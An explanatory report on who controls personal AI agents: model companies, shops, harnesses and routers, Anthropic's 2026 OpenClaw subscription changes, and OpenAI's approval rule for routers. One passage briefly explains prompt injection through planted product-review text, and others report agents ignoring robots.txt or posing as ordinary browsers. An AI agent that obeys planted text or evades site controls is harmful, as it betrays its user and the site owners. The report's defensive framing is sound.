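# Personal AI agents and commercial platforms: who controls model access, site access and the agent itself

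## What a personal agent is made of and who can stop it

A personal agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks for one user, such as buying a product, booking a hotel or negotiating a price. The user states the goal in ordinary language, and the agent searches, clicks and fills in forms. Most personal agents run on a model owned by a model company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which trains models and sells access to them. The agents act on commercial platforms, which are shops, marketplaces and messaging services owned by other firms. Any of these companies can cut an agent off or change what it may do, and in 2025 and 2026 several did. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping agent. eBay banned agents that buy without human review, WhatsApp excluded rival assistants, and Anthropic changed its rules on which agents could run on a Claude subscription.

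### One errand from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent for road running shoes in size 42, for less than €120 including delivery. The request goes first to the harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. A language model only takes in text and images and produces text, so the harness opens the browser and presses the buttons. The model usually runs on the model company's servers, and the harness reaches it through the model API, the interface other software uses to send it requests. The company normally bills by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word or part of one.

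OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes a loop between the harness and the model. The harness, which OpenAI describes as "the hands on the keyboard and mouse", sends the task to the model. The model returns a list of actions, such as clicking at a point, typing words, scrolling, waiting or taking a screenshot. The harness carries them out in order and sends back a screenshot of the result. This repeats until the model returns an answer with no further actions. Google's *Computer Use* describes the same cycle for its Gemini models, and Anthropic's *Computer use tool* says that the developer's application runs each action "in your own environment" and then calls the API again.

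To buy the shoes, the agent repeats this cycle through the shop's search box, the size filter, a few product pages, the basket, the address form and the payment page. Each turn sends a request to the model company, so if the errand takes thirty turns, the company has thirty chances to refuse it and receives thirty screenshots of the user's shopping. Some harnesses let the model write short scripts that read the page's code directly, which can save time and tokens, but the requests still go to the model company's servers.

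An agent's mistakes start to cost money at the payment step. OpenAI advises developers to let the agent do as much safe work as it can, then have it ask the user immediately before any financial transaction. Because this is advice on how to build a harness, the developer of each agent decides whether the user can review the basket before the agent pays.

### Who owns the parts

The errand needs five parts, which often belong to four different companies. Each company sets terms of service, the contract for anyone who uses its site, account or API.

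| Part | Owner | Governing contract | How the owner can refuse, slow or alter the errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The agent's maker | The maker's terms of service, or an open-source licence | Close the account, cap use, favour some shops, leave out a confirmation step |
| Model API | The model company | API terms and usage policy | Revoke access, limit requests, raise the price, replace the model or train it to decline |
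| The user's login | The shop runs the account; the user holds the password | The shop's terms of service | Suspend the account, demand a one-time code |
| The shop's site | The shop or marketplace | The shop's terms of service | Block the agent's network address, set a puzzle that programs fail, change the page |
| Payment method | The card issuer or wallet company | Cardholder or wallet agreement | Decline the charge, ask for confirmation, freeze the card |

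Different contracts bind the agent's maker and its user. When the maker buys model access through an API, the maker is the model company's customer, so OpenAI tells developers to keep their applications in line with its usage policy and business terms. The user may have no contract with the model company, even though it can stop the agent from finishing a task. At a shop, however, the agent uses the user's own login, so the user's account is at risk if the agent breaks the shop's rules.

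Users can see a refusal, but they may not notice an altered errand, because the shoes still arrive when the harness ranks one retailer first or a shop changes the price on its page. Outsiders can also interfere through prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it, such as in a product review, to make the agent follow them instead of its user. OpenAI's guide tells developers to treat everything on a page as untrusted and to count only the user's direct instructions as permission.

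The model API is the part with the fewest suppliers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 and found that almost all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Apart from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, only Chinese developers ran their own models. A price rise or outage at one of those three companies can therefore affect many agents at once.

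In practice, the shop can turn away only the agents it recognises. A visiting program normally identifies itself to a website with a line of text called a user-agent string. Seven of the 30 agents published stable strings and network addresses that a site could check. Six explicitly used strings like those of the Chrome browser, together with home or local network addresses, and so resembled ordinary visitors. Sites can also post a file called robots.txt, which lists what automated programs should not visit, but compliance is voluntary, and Staufer and colleagues report that agents acting for a user often ignore it.

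### Three designs

Agents differ in where the browser runs, and this determines which owner in the table has the most leverage. *FP-Agent* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting browsing agents, covers five commercial products chosen partly because they differ in this respect: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus. It also covers two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern.

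A local agent, such as Claude for Chrome or Comet, works in the user's own browser or computer. Its requests reach the shop from the user's home connection and carry the logins already stored in the browser, so the shop has trouble telling the agent from the user. The user can watch the window and close it. The model still runs remotely, so the model company has just as much control over the task.

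A hosted agent works in a browser on a company's servers. ChatGPT Agent, for example, runs on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so OpenAI controls the model, the harness and the browser. The user has to log in to the shop through that browser. Shops see traffic from a data centre and can block a whole range of addresses at once. ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the index to sign its requests cryptographically, which lets a shop verify where they come from and reliably admit or refuse the agent.

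In the remaining design, the harness doesn't use the shop's pages. It sends structured requests to an interface the shop provides for software, such as requests to search for shoes, add a pair to the basket or charge a card. This avoids problems with misread buttons and broken page layouts. But the shop chooses which products and prices the interface returns and which agents may connect, so an agent that relies on such interfaces can shop only where it has permission.

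### What control the user has

A user's practical control over an errand consists of being able to set the goal, see what the agent did, stop it, undo the result, and switch to another agent or model. An agent may offer only some of these abilities.

The user sets the goal by typing it, but the typed sentence leaves a lot open. "Under €120" does not settle whether a €119 pair beats a better-reviewed pair at €95, or whether a sponsored listing counts. The harness and the model fill these gaps, and they may fill them differently in a platform agent, which a company builds to serve its own interests, than in an agent advocate, which represents only its user.

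Ten of the 30 agents in the index gave detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and six showed only a summary of their reasoning. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four ran autonomously with no documented stop option, and in two of the five browser agents, Comet and Browser Use, users could not easily step in once a task had begun. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the agents, so a missing entry may mean only that the company did not document the feature. Thirteen of the 30 were business tools, so the totals are only a rough guide to shopping agents. Even with a good stop option, a shopper has to use it before the charge goes through.

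After that, the user can only try to undo the purchase. The agent can do little about it alone, because the shop decides whether to take the shoes back and the card issuer decides whether to reverse the payment. OpenAI's guide therefore emphasizes confirmation before purchases and other actions that are hard to reverse.

A user who can take an errand elsewhere is harder for the companies to exploit. Nine of the 30 agents explicitly let users choose among model providers, which was typical of the business tools. Seven had an open-source harness. A user with an open harness could in principle connect it to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on hardware of their choice, and stop relying on a model company. The errand would still depend on the shop and the card issuer, and the user would have to rebuild whatever the old agent had stored about sizes, addresses and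 past orders.

### The shopping bots of the 1990s

Online shops were blocking shopping programs long before language models. In 1995 Andersen Consulting launched BargainFinder, a program that looked up the price of a music CD at several internet stores. Some stores blocked every connection from its address. Crowston and MacInnes (2001), in *The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices*, note that shops could also change their page layout often enough to break the program, limit price requests to the pace of a human shopper, or make visitors log in and click through a series of pages. All of these defences would still hamper an agent today, though a model that reads screenshots copes with a new layout far better than a hand-coded program did.

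They also give a simple account of which sellers block agents. Suppose a cheap shop and an expensive one sell the same goods, and an agent appears. The profit changes below are invented, and only their order matters. If both shops accept the agent, the cheap shop gains 2 and the expensive one loses 3. If only the expensive shop blocks it, the cheap one gains 1 and the expensive one loses 2. If only the cheap shop blocks it, the cheap one loses 1 and the expensive one gains 2. If both block it, nothing changes. The cheap shop does better by accepting the agent whatever its rival does, so the expensive shop blocks it to lose 2 rather than 3. Crowston and MacInnes expected sellers of distinctive goods to welcome agents, and sellers of commodities and branded goods to resist them unless their costs were low. Most of the agents they looked at fitted this pattern. A prominent exception was shopper.com,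 which compared prices in a market where they had expected resistance. Their account predicts blocking for running shoes from a known brand that dozens of retailers sell.

Some early agents also changed hands. The web portal Excite bought Netbot, the maker of the Jango shopping agent, in October 1997. Excite then turned Jango into a hosted agent that ran on its own site, as the columnist Tweney described at the time.

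The best-known legal fight of the period was between eBay and Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees that collected listings in bulk so buyers could search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. The two firms failed to agree on a licence in 1999, mainly because eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query its site only when a user made a request, while Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings continually into its own database. eBay then blocked 169 network addresses, and Bidder's Edge got round the blocks by routing its requests through other people's servers.

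In May 2000, in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.*, the federal judge Ronald Whyte ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using automated programs to copy eBay's listings without written permission. He relied on trespass to chattels, an old claim for interference with someone's movable property, in this case eBay's servers. Bidder's Edge made about 100,000 requests a day, at most 1.53% of the total even by eBay's figures. That load was small, but Whyte was persuaded by the prospect of imitators, whose combined traffic could slow the site or bring it down, and by eBay's basic right to exclude others from its property. Bidder's Edge closed its site in February 2001.

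The precedent soon lost some of its force when the Supreme Court of California ruled, in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), that electronic contact is a trespass only if it damages a computer system or impairs its functioning. The court refused to read the eBay decision as saying that unauthorised use alone was enough. An agent buying one pair of shoes opens roughly the pages its owner would have opened, and it looks things up only when a user wants them, as eBay had asked Bidder's Edge to do. A shop would struggle to show that this impaired its system, unless it could point to many such agents. eBay had also sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, where the argument starts with whether access was permitted rather than how much load it caused. Whyte did not need to decide that claim.

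## OpenClaw and the changing rules for Claude subscriptions

The shopping bots of the 1990s ran on their makers' own code, so shops were their main obstacle. An agent built on a language model also depends on the company that provides the model. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source harness that people install on their own computers, where they can read and change its code. It needs a model, and many users used Claude, which runs on Anthropic's servers. Between January and October 2026, Anthropic repeatedly changed whether and how subscribers could use their Claude plans to run OpenClaw.

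### A harness on the user's own machine

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that he wanted to see what a language model would do with a lasting memory, access to tools and a link to messaging apps. Users message the agent on WhatsApp or Telegram, and it works on their home computer. Anthropic objected that the name sounded like Claude, so the project became Moltbot in late January and OpenClaw three days later. The Next Web put the number of running copies at more than 135,000 in early April.

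Steinberger presented local storage as an advantage over ChatGPT because the agent's memories are "just files in your laptop". The reviewer Federico Viticci, quoted by Cassinelli in *OpenClaw Showed Me What the Future of Personal AI Assistants Looks Like*, ran the agent on Claude Opus 4.5 and used it through Telegram to control lights, speakers and a Gmail account.

Users could pay for Claude through an API key or a subscription. An API key is a code that identifies a paying developer account, which Anthropic charges for every token. A subscription has a flat monthly fee of $20, $100 or $200 and comes with a usage allowance that refills every few hours and every week. Anthropic meant the subscription for its own programs, such as the Claude apps and its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code signs in through OAuth, where the user logs in on Anthropic's site and the program receives an access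 token that stands in for the password. Other harnesses could use the same access token to draw on the subscription's allowance.

A flat fee works for the seller if most customers stay well below their limits. OpenClaw can keep using the model at night, when people stop typing. By default, it also ran a "heartbeat" that prompted the model every half hour to check whether any task was due.

### From January to October 2026

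Anthropic first acted against outside harnesses in general. According to the software vendor Atoms, it began rejecting subscription logins from other programs on 9 January, without a public announcement. Users saw an error message saying that their credential was valid only for Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". The blocked programs included OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex.

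In February Anthropic added the restriction to its documentation, barring the use of subscription logins in "any other product, tool, or service", including its own Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. Shihipar first said that people could experiment freely but should use API keys for commercial work. He apologised 51 minutes later, called the text a documentation clean-up and wrote that nothing was changing for the Agent SDK. AI Agents Gone Wild's *When documentation updates go wrong* points out that the restrictive wording was still there.

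Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced the cut-off late on Friday 3 April, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*. Anthropic's email, which a subscriber posted in the Hacker News discussion *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, set the deadline at noon Pacific time the next day, so subscribers had less than a day's notice. Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin had tried to negotiate and, by their own account, won a one-week delay, which suggests that they knew of the plan well before subscribers did.

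From that Saturday, OpenClaw users had to switch on "extra usage", which Anthropic bills by the token on top of the plan, or use an API key. The rule applied first to OpenClaw and was to spread to all outside harnesses. Anthropic also offered a one-time credit of $20 for Pro, $100 for Max 5x and $200 for Max 20x and Team, according to its *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans*. To receive it, subscribers had to enable extra usage and claim the credit by 17 April. They could also get up to 30% off usage bought in advance. Claude still worked in OpenClaw for anyone willing to pay by the token, although several headlines called the change a ban.

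It remained unclear whether Anthropic allowed one route, in which OpenClaw starts Claude Code in the background and passes it a task with the command "claude -p". This command runs Claude Code without a person at the keyboard. Steinberger wrote on Hacker News that Cherny had publicly allowed this, so he had built around it and turned off the heartbeat for it by default. But Anthropic kept blocking parts of the standing instructions that OpenClaw sends to the model. Another commenter, who ran "claude -p" on temporary virtual machines, got an error message about third-party apps. OpenClaw's developers then reported that Anthropic staff had approved the route again.

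In May Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for outside harnesses, the Agent SDK and "claude -p", to start on 15 June. Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, told users the credit would be $20 on Pro, $100 on Max 5x and $200 on Max 20x. It would buy tokens at API rates, and unused credit would expire each month. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* explains that users who ran out could not use the plan's ordinary allowance instead. The credit was a cut for people who already ran agents through Claude Code, because it replaced an allowance that covered much more usage. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that many of them replied angrily and some announced that they were moving to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

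Anthropic dropped the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to begin. In an update that day to the support page *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, it described the change as paused and said that the Agent SDK, "claude -p" and third-party apps still drew on subscription limits. On 7 October it added a new monthly API credit to the same page, this time on top of the plan's allowance.

### What a subscription covers now

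Accounts of the current rules differ because Claude subscribers now have two allowances, and the same program can draw on either. The command "claude -p" counts against the plan's usage limits if the user signs in to Claude Code with a subscription, but it uses the monthly credit if the user gives Claude Code an API key from an account linked to the plan.

The Max 5x plan is now called Max and Max 20x is now called Ultra, with the same fees and weekly limits, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

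| How the user runs Claude | Draws on plan limits? | Draws on the monthly API credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps, or Claude Code with a person typing | Yes | No |
| OpenClaw through a signed-in copy of Claude Code | Yes | No |
| OpenClaw with an API key from the linked account | No | Yes, on Max, Ultra and Team |
| Another harness that uses the subscription login directly | Unclear; Anthropic bars developers from offering it | No |

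The credit is $100 a month on Max and $200 on Ultra, according to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. A Team plan gets $20 or $100 per seat, up to $500 in total. Free, Pro and Enterprise customers get no credit, although Anthropic's May plan had included the $20 Pro subscribers. Unused credit expires at the end of each billing cycle. If the credit runs out, requests stop unless the user has bought more.

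The last row of the table is unclear because Anthropic's statements are not fully consistent. The June update listed "third-party app usage" among the uses that drew on plan limits, while the October update mentions only the Agent SDK and "claude -p". The blogger Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, describes using a Claude subscription in July to sign in to Pi, an open-source harness. Pi displayed a warning that Anthropic would bill this as extra usage, and Junaid found that it did.

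The contract is stricter than the support page. In *Legal and compliance*, Anthropic forbids outside developers from offering Claude login in their applications or routing requests through their users' subscription credentials, and it reserves the right to enforce this without notice. The same terms let a user sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, even one that another company hosts. A subscriber is therefore most clearly within the terms when OpenClaw reaches the model through Claude Code.

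OpenClaw is built for that arrangement but also offers a riskier option. Its guide *Anthropic* describes how Claude Code can issue a long-lived login token for the user to paste into OpenClaw. OpenClaw then contacts Anthropic directly and identifies itself with a Claude Code version number. The terms forbid developers to "collect, store, or intermediate" such credentials. Because the token stays on the user's machine, it is arguable whether OpenClaw's developers collect anything. Anthropic could still block this route, as it did in January.

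### What the same work costs by the token

Viticci's week with OpenClaw is a useful example of what heavy personal use costs. Viticci used 180 million tokens on the Anthropic API, and told the technology writer Gruber (2026) that the bill was about $560, with far more input than output. That is roughly 26 million tokens and $80 a day. At that rate, thirty days would cost about $2,400, twelve times the fee for the $200 plan.

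The price of the same volume at current rates also depends on how much of the input is read from a cache. An agent sends its instructions, memory and conversation back to the model at every turn, so most of its input is text the model has already processed. Anthropic can cache that text and charge much less to read it again. With Opus 5.5, a million tokens of fresh input cost $4 and a million from the cache cost $0.20, according to Anthropic's and OpenClaw's price lists. Storing text in the cache for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, points out that equal token counts can therefore produce very different bills.

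The table below shows two prices for thirty days of use, assuming that 99% of Viticci's tokens were input. The first price is without caching. The second is for a harness that reads 90% of the input from the cache and stores the rest there for five minutes. The rates for Fable 5.2, which costs twice as much as Opus 5.5, come from the developer Willison.

| Model | Fresh input / output, per million tokens | 30 days, no cache | 30 days, 90% cached |
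|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $80 | $20 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $1,600 | $340 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $3,200 | $670 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $6,400 | $1,200 |

On Opus 5.5, this user would pay between 3 and 16 times the $200 fee. On Haiku 5.5, a small model, the bill would be no higher than the price of a subscription, though the price rises fivefold when a single request exceeds 100,000 tokens. The choice of model and the design of the harness both affect the cost more than the choice of subscription tier.

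The Next Web wrote that some users faced cost increases of 10 to 50 times. A fiftyfold increase would take a $20 subscription to $1,000 a month and a $200 subscription to $10,000 a month, or $333 a day, which is four times what Viticci spent. Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars* describes a user whose agent sent 120,000 tokens at each heartbeat check, at about $0.75 a time. At 48 checks a day, the heartbeat alone would cost $36 a day, or $1,080 a month.

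Much of that expense was avoidable. The five-minute cache expires between half-hourly checks, so each check costs full price. With Anthropic's one-hour cache, the same checks on Opus 5.5 would cost about $35 a month instead of $690.

A cost fifty times higher was therefore possible for someone on the cheapest plan with wasteful settings, provided the plan's limits had allowed that much use. But the figure is a poor guide to what most people paid. The Next Web did not identify the users, and its other figures vary widely. It put a full day of autonomous running at $1,000 to $5,000, which over a month would be at least 150 times the price of the $200 plan, but it also cited analysts who saw a gap of "more than five times". Its price for Opus 4.6, $15 for input and $75 for output, is three times what Anthropic listed for Opus 4.7, released twelve days later. Today a subscriber who runs OpenClaw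 through Claude Code pays nothing extra until the plan's limits run out.

Metered billing also makes users bear the cost of waste, which Anthropic absorbed under a flat fee, and they may have trouble seeing that waste. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts by OpenClaw users, found that bills didn't show which actions had caused the charges. One user found they had been "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day". Another had set an alert at 40,000 tokens and scheduled regular clean-ups of the agent's context, but single messages still used more than 100,000 tokens.

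### Capacity or competition

Anthropic said it made the change because it had too little computing capacity. In its April email, the company said outside harnesses "put an outsized strain on our systems" and that it had to prioritize customers of its core products. Cherny added that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

There is good evidence that the strain was real and predated OpenClaw. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits because some people ran Claude Code around the clock, including one who had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). For ordinary use, Anthropic reports an average of about $13 per developer per working day at API rates across its business customers, with 90% below $30. Viticci's $80 a day was about six times that average.

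But those round-the-clock users were running Anthropic's own harness. Subscriptions already had limits, and a user who hits a limit stops costing Anthropic money whichever program sent the requests. Several people on Hacker News asked why Anthropic did not apply the same limits to OpenClaw. Cherny answered that Anthropic had designed its own tools to reuse processed text through caching, while outside tools often failed to, so the same work cost more to serve. The heartbeat figures support his explanation. Cherny also submitted changes to OpenClaw's code to improve its caching, which suggests that the aim was not to kill it. The caching argument is weaker for OpenClaw running through Claude Code, where Steinberger had switched the heartbeat off and Anthropic still blocked the agent's instructions.

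Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into "their closed harness" and then locking out open source. The dates in Anthropic's *Release notes* partly fit his accusation. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, appeared on 12 January 2026, three days after the first block. It gained scheduled tasks on 25 February, control from a phone on 17 March and the ability to operate the user's computer on 23 March, twelve days before the cut-off. In October Anthropic launched Duet, a separate app in which Claude works as a proactive agent.

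However, Claude offered memory to some subscribers in October 2025, before OpenClaw existed, and its Chrome extension could run scheduled tasks from 24 November. Both are obvious features for any personal agent, so the order of release cannot show copying. The policy was not a response to Steinberger's new job, since the January block came a month earlier. Steinberger also had an interest in the outcome, because OpenAI had promised to support OpenClaw and was competing for the same subscribers.

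The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic had limited capacity to sell at a discount, and it reserved the discount for its own harness. A subscriber could have Cowork run scheduled tasks all month within the plan, but had to pay API rates for OpenClaw to do similar work. This policy saved computing power and gave Cowork a price advantage that had little to do with which agent was better.

Anthropic then loosened the rules under pressure from customers and rivals. It paused the June plan after the complaints. In July it kept its strongest general model in the $100 and $200 plans, after intending to sell that model only by the token. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, credits competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the July decision.

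### Google and OpenAI

Google responded to the same practice by suspending accounts. In February 2026, subscribers who had connected OpenClaw through the login for Antigravity, Google's coding tool, lost access to Antigravity. A suspension is harsher than a new price because the subscriber also loses the official product. Anthropic's subscribers kept Claude Code and the apps after 4 April, although one OpenClaw user on Hacker News reported an email that threatened a ban.

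OpenAI, by contrast, let people use their Codex subscriptions in outside harnesses, and OpenClaw lists this as a supported option. The permission seems to have rested on posts by OpenAI employees, and Hacker News users who asked for a formal policy could not find one. OpenClaw's Claude Code route had much the same basis in April. OpenAI is more formal with routers, which are services that pass its models on to other customers, and requires them to get its approval. In October, after Anthropic introduced its monthly API credits, OpenAI introduced its own for eligible ChatGPT subscribers. Such credits give outside harnesses an authorised route but cap the discount at a fixed sum.

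### What owning the harness protected

OpenClaw's users kept their agent when they lost subscription pricing for Claude in April. Its code, memory files and links to their messages and devices were on their own machines, so Anthropic could not remove them. Users could connect the same agent to GPT, Gemini or DeepSeek, or to an open-weight model on their own hardware. The project also continued after its founder left, and a nonprofit foundation now runs it, according to Amplifying's *OpenClaw*.

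Switching models still has drawbacks. Recent Claude models keep hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation, and OpenClaw's guide warns that no other model can read what Sonnet 5.5 has retained. A user who switches keeps the memory files but loses part of the work in progress. Settings and instructions tuned for one model may also work less well with another.

Users owned the harness but had no say over the model's price, how much notice they received or which programs their login worked with. OpenClaw's developers now warn that Anthropic can change its billing without a new OpenClaw release. Even paying by the token does not guarantee access to a particular model. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July.

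Subscribers have had little formal recourse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, reports that a US judge has allowed some claims over Anthropic's promise of "5x or 20x more usage" on its Max plans to proceed and dismissed others. The case is about how much usage Anthropic advertised, so a ruling for the subscribers would not by itself give them a right to use that allowance through a harness of their choice.

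## OpenAI's rules for services that pass on its models

OpenClaw's users could respond to Anthropic's changes by moving their agent to another company's model. A model router, also called an AI gateway, makes that move quick because it accepts requests in one format and passes them on to models from many companies. Since 20 November 2026, any such service has needed OpenAI's approval to pass on OpenAI's models. The rule can affect agents that reach those models through a router, even if the agents' makers and users have never dealt with OpenAI.

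### Why agent makers use routers

Model companies design their APIs differently, so developers have to rewrite code when they switch between them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard*. OpenAI has proposed a shared format, which would suit its existing customers best because they would not have to change anything.

A router does the translation instead. A developer using OpenRouter, one of the best-known routers, points the harness at OpenRouter's address and can then switch models by changing only the model name, according to OpenRouter's product page *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. Vercel, a web-hosting company, sells a similar gateway that also tracks usage and cost. Its customers don't need accounts with the model companies.

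Price is one reason to switch models. In the OpenClaw example, a month of heavy use with caching cost between $20 on Haiku 5.5 and $1,200 on Fable 5.2. A harness can therefore save a lot by sending routine checks to a small model and difficult steps to a large one. Makers also switch when a better model comes out, or when their current supplier suspends them or stops allowing what their agent does.

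When a provider returns an error, OpenRouter automatically sends the request to the next-best provider. But if a model declines a task in its text reply, OpenRouter receives no error, so the harness or the user has to detect the refusal.

OpenRouter offers more than 300 models at the model companies' own prices and adds a 5.5% fee when customers top up their balance, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. On a monthly bill of $670, the fee comes to about $37. Less obviously, the router also becomes one more company that can stop or alter an errand. It can read every request, including the screenshots of the user's shopping, and it could change the model's instructions before the harness carries them out.

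### What the rule requires

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require "prior review and approval" for any service through which third parties "directly access OpenAI models". An app that only uses an OpenAI model to run its own features is exempt. OpenAI published this change on 21 October 2026, thirty days before it took effect. Its *Safety* news page lists a post from the same day called *Broad access through consistent standards*.

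EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave model routers and AI gateways as examples of services that need approval. The exemption for apps covers only the approval step, so an app must still follow the rest of the policies.

An approved service must keep safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected violations and act on them, and coordinate enforcement. Huxiu takes the last duty to mean that a user banned by one router must be banned by the others too. EconoTimes describes it more loosely, as aligning enforcement across services.

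Coordination depends on telling users apart. A router typically sends many people's requests through one API key, so OpenAI sees a single customer and can only cut off all of them or none. OpenAI lets services attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user without revealing who they are. Under OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks*, which mainly concerns suspicious biology and chemistry requests, every later GPT-5 request from a blocked identifier returns an error. In the guide, OpenAI also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts and warns that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

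The usage policies allow appeals against mistaken enforcement, but the developer guide says OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. Services that OpenAI restricts have somewhat better prospects. According to Huxiu, the announcement says OpenAI will reconsider if their conduct, commitments or safeguards improve enough, but it doesn't explain how.

Until October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications through an "App Review", according to the changelog in its usage policies. About two weeks after ending that requirement, OpenAI also dropped registration and relied on monitoring instead. The 2026 rule brings back prior approval, but only for intermediaries.

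### Three agents under the rule

Suppose a small company sells the shoe-buying agent from the first example and calls OpenAI's API with its own key. It needs no approval, because the model powers the company's own product. However, the policy does not define "directly", and some agents are borderline. For example, a shopping agent that will also write essays and code gives its users something close to the bare model. If the company let customers connect their own software to the model through its servers, it would almost certainly need approval.

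If a user runs OpenClaw at home with their own OpenAI API key, requests go straight from their computer to OpenAI, so nobody is passing on access and nobody needs approval. The user is OpenAI's customer and is responsible for what the agent does. (Using a ChatGPT subscription instead of a key falls under the separate permissions described in the previous section.) The position is less clear if the user pastes the key into an agent that runs on its maker's servers. OpenAI's contract forbids customers from transferring API keys to a third party, and storing a key with a hosted agent might count as a transfer.

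If an agent goes through a router, only the router, not the agent's maker, needs OpenAI's approval. If OpenAI refuses the router, every agent connected to it loses OpenAI's models on the same day but keeps the others. The maker could then open an account with OpenAI directly, which would mean a second bill and some new code. Open-weight models are less vulnerable to this kind of cut-off. OpenRouter and Vercel both offer GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI model that other companies can run on their own servers, so OpenAI cannot disable it by refusing requests.

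All three agents must also follow OpenAI's rule against automating high-stakes actions "without human review" in areas that include housing, insurance, and financial activities and credit. Buying shoes is unlikely to count, but signing a lease or taking out a loan probably would. The policy leaves open whether a click from the user is enough review.

### Powers already in the contract

OpenAI could stop or change an agent long before November 2026. The table is based on the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its contract with API and business customers.

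| Subject | What the contract provides | What it means for an agent's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | OpenAI "may limit or suspend Customer's access" for a breach of its policies, a legal requirement or a security emergency | Every user can lose the agent at once, without notice where OpenAI reasonably needs to act first |
| Changes to the service | OpenAI must give notice of an update that "materially reduces the Services functionality" | The maker has five business days to decide whether to end the contract, and cannot insist on the old version |
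| Prices | New prices apply fourteen days after OpenAI posts them | The maker has two weeks to raise its own prices or switch models |
| End users | "Customer is responsible for all activities that occur under its Account" | The maker answers for what its users do, and OpenAI can ask it to close a user's account |
| Resale | Customers may not "resell or lease access" to an account, or trade API keys | A router built on ordinary accounts was already at risk |

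The approval rule seems less drastic in light of the last row. OpenAI already prohibited much of what unofficial resellers do, and the new rule gives services that pass on its models an authorised way to do so.

Other documents extend these powers. The usage policies let OpenAI withhold access whenever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or "anyone else", which is broader than the contract's grounds for suspension. The *Service terms* (2026) override the main agreement where the two conflict. They also require API customers to ensure that their end users follow OpenAI's technical documentation. That documentation advises that an agent should ask before it spends money, so this advice may carry more legal weight than a recommendation usually would.

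A maker who loses access has limited remedies. The contract requires arbitration of disputes. With a few exceptions, such as gross negligence, it rules out claims for lost profits and caps damages at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Under that cap, a company that spent $50,000 on tokens in those months could recover at most $50,000, even if it had built a $2 million business on them.

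Model companies also retire models, even when no customer has done anything wrong. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 Preview from its API, and switched it off three months later. In its documentation that year, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Requests to the model would fail once it was retired. An agent's maker can usually move to a newer model in that time, but the agent may then rank shoes differently or ask the user for confirmation less often, even though the maker has not changed the harness.

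### Windsurf, ownership rules and board games

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in agent. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice before removing nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity Windsurf bought from it. The press reported at the time that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

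Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other hosting companies, stopped offering the affected models to free users and let people connect their own Anthropic keys. Anthropic's decision applied to Windsurf as a company, so users who had their own contract with Anthropic could keep using Claude in the same editor. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Cognition, another maker of coding agents, bought Windsurf and announced that Windsurf had access to Claude again. Nothing Windsurf's users did caused the loss or return of the models, and the change of owner suggests that rivalry influenced Anthropic's decision more than capacity did.

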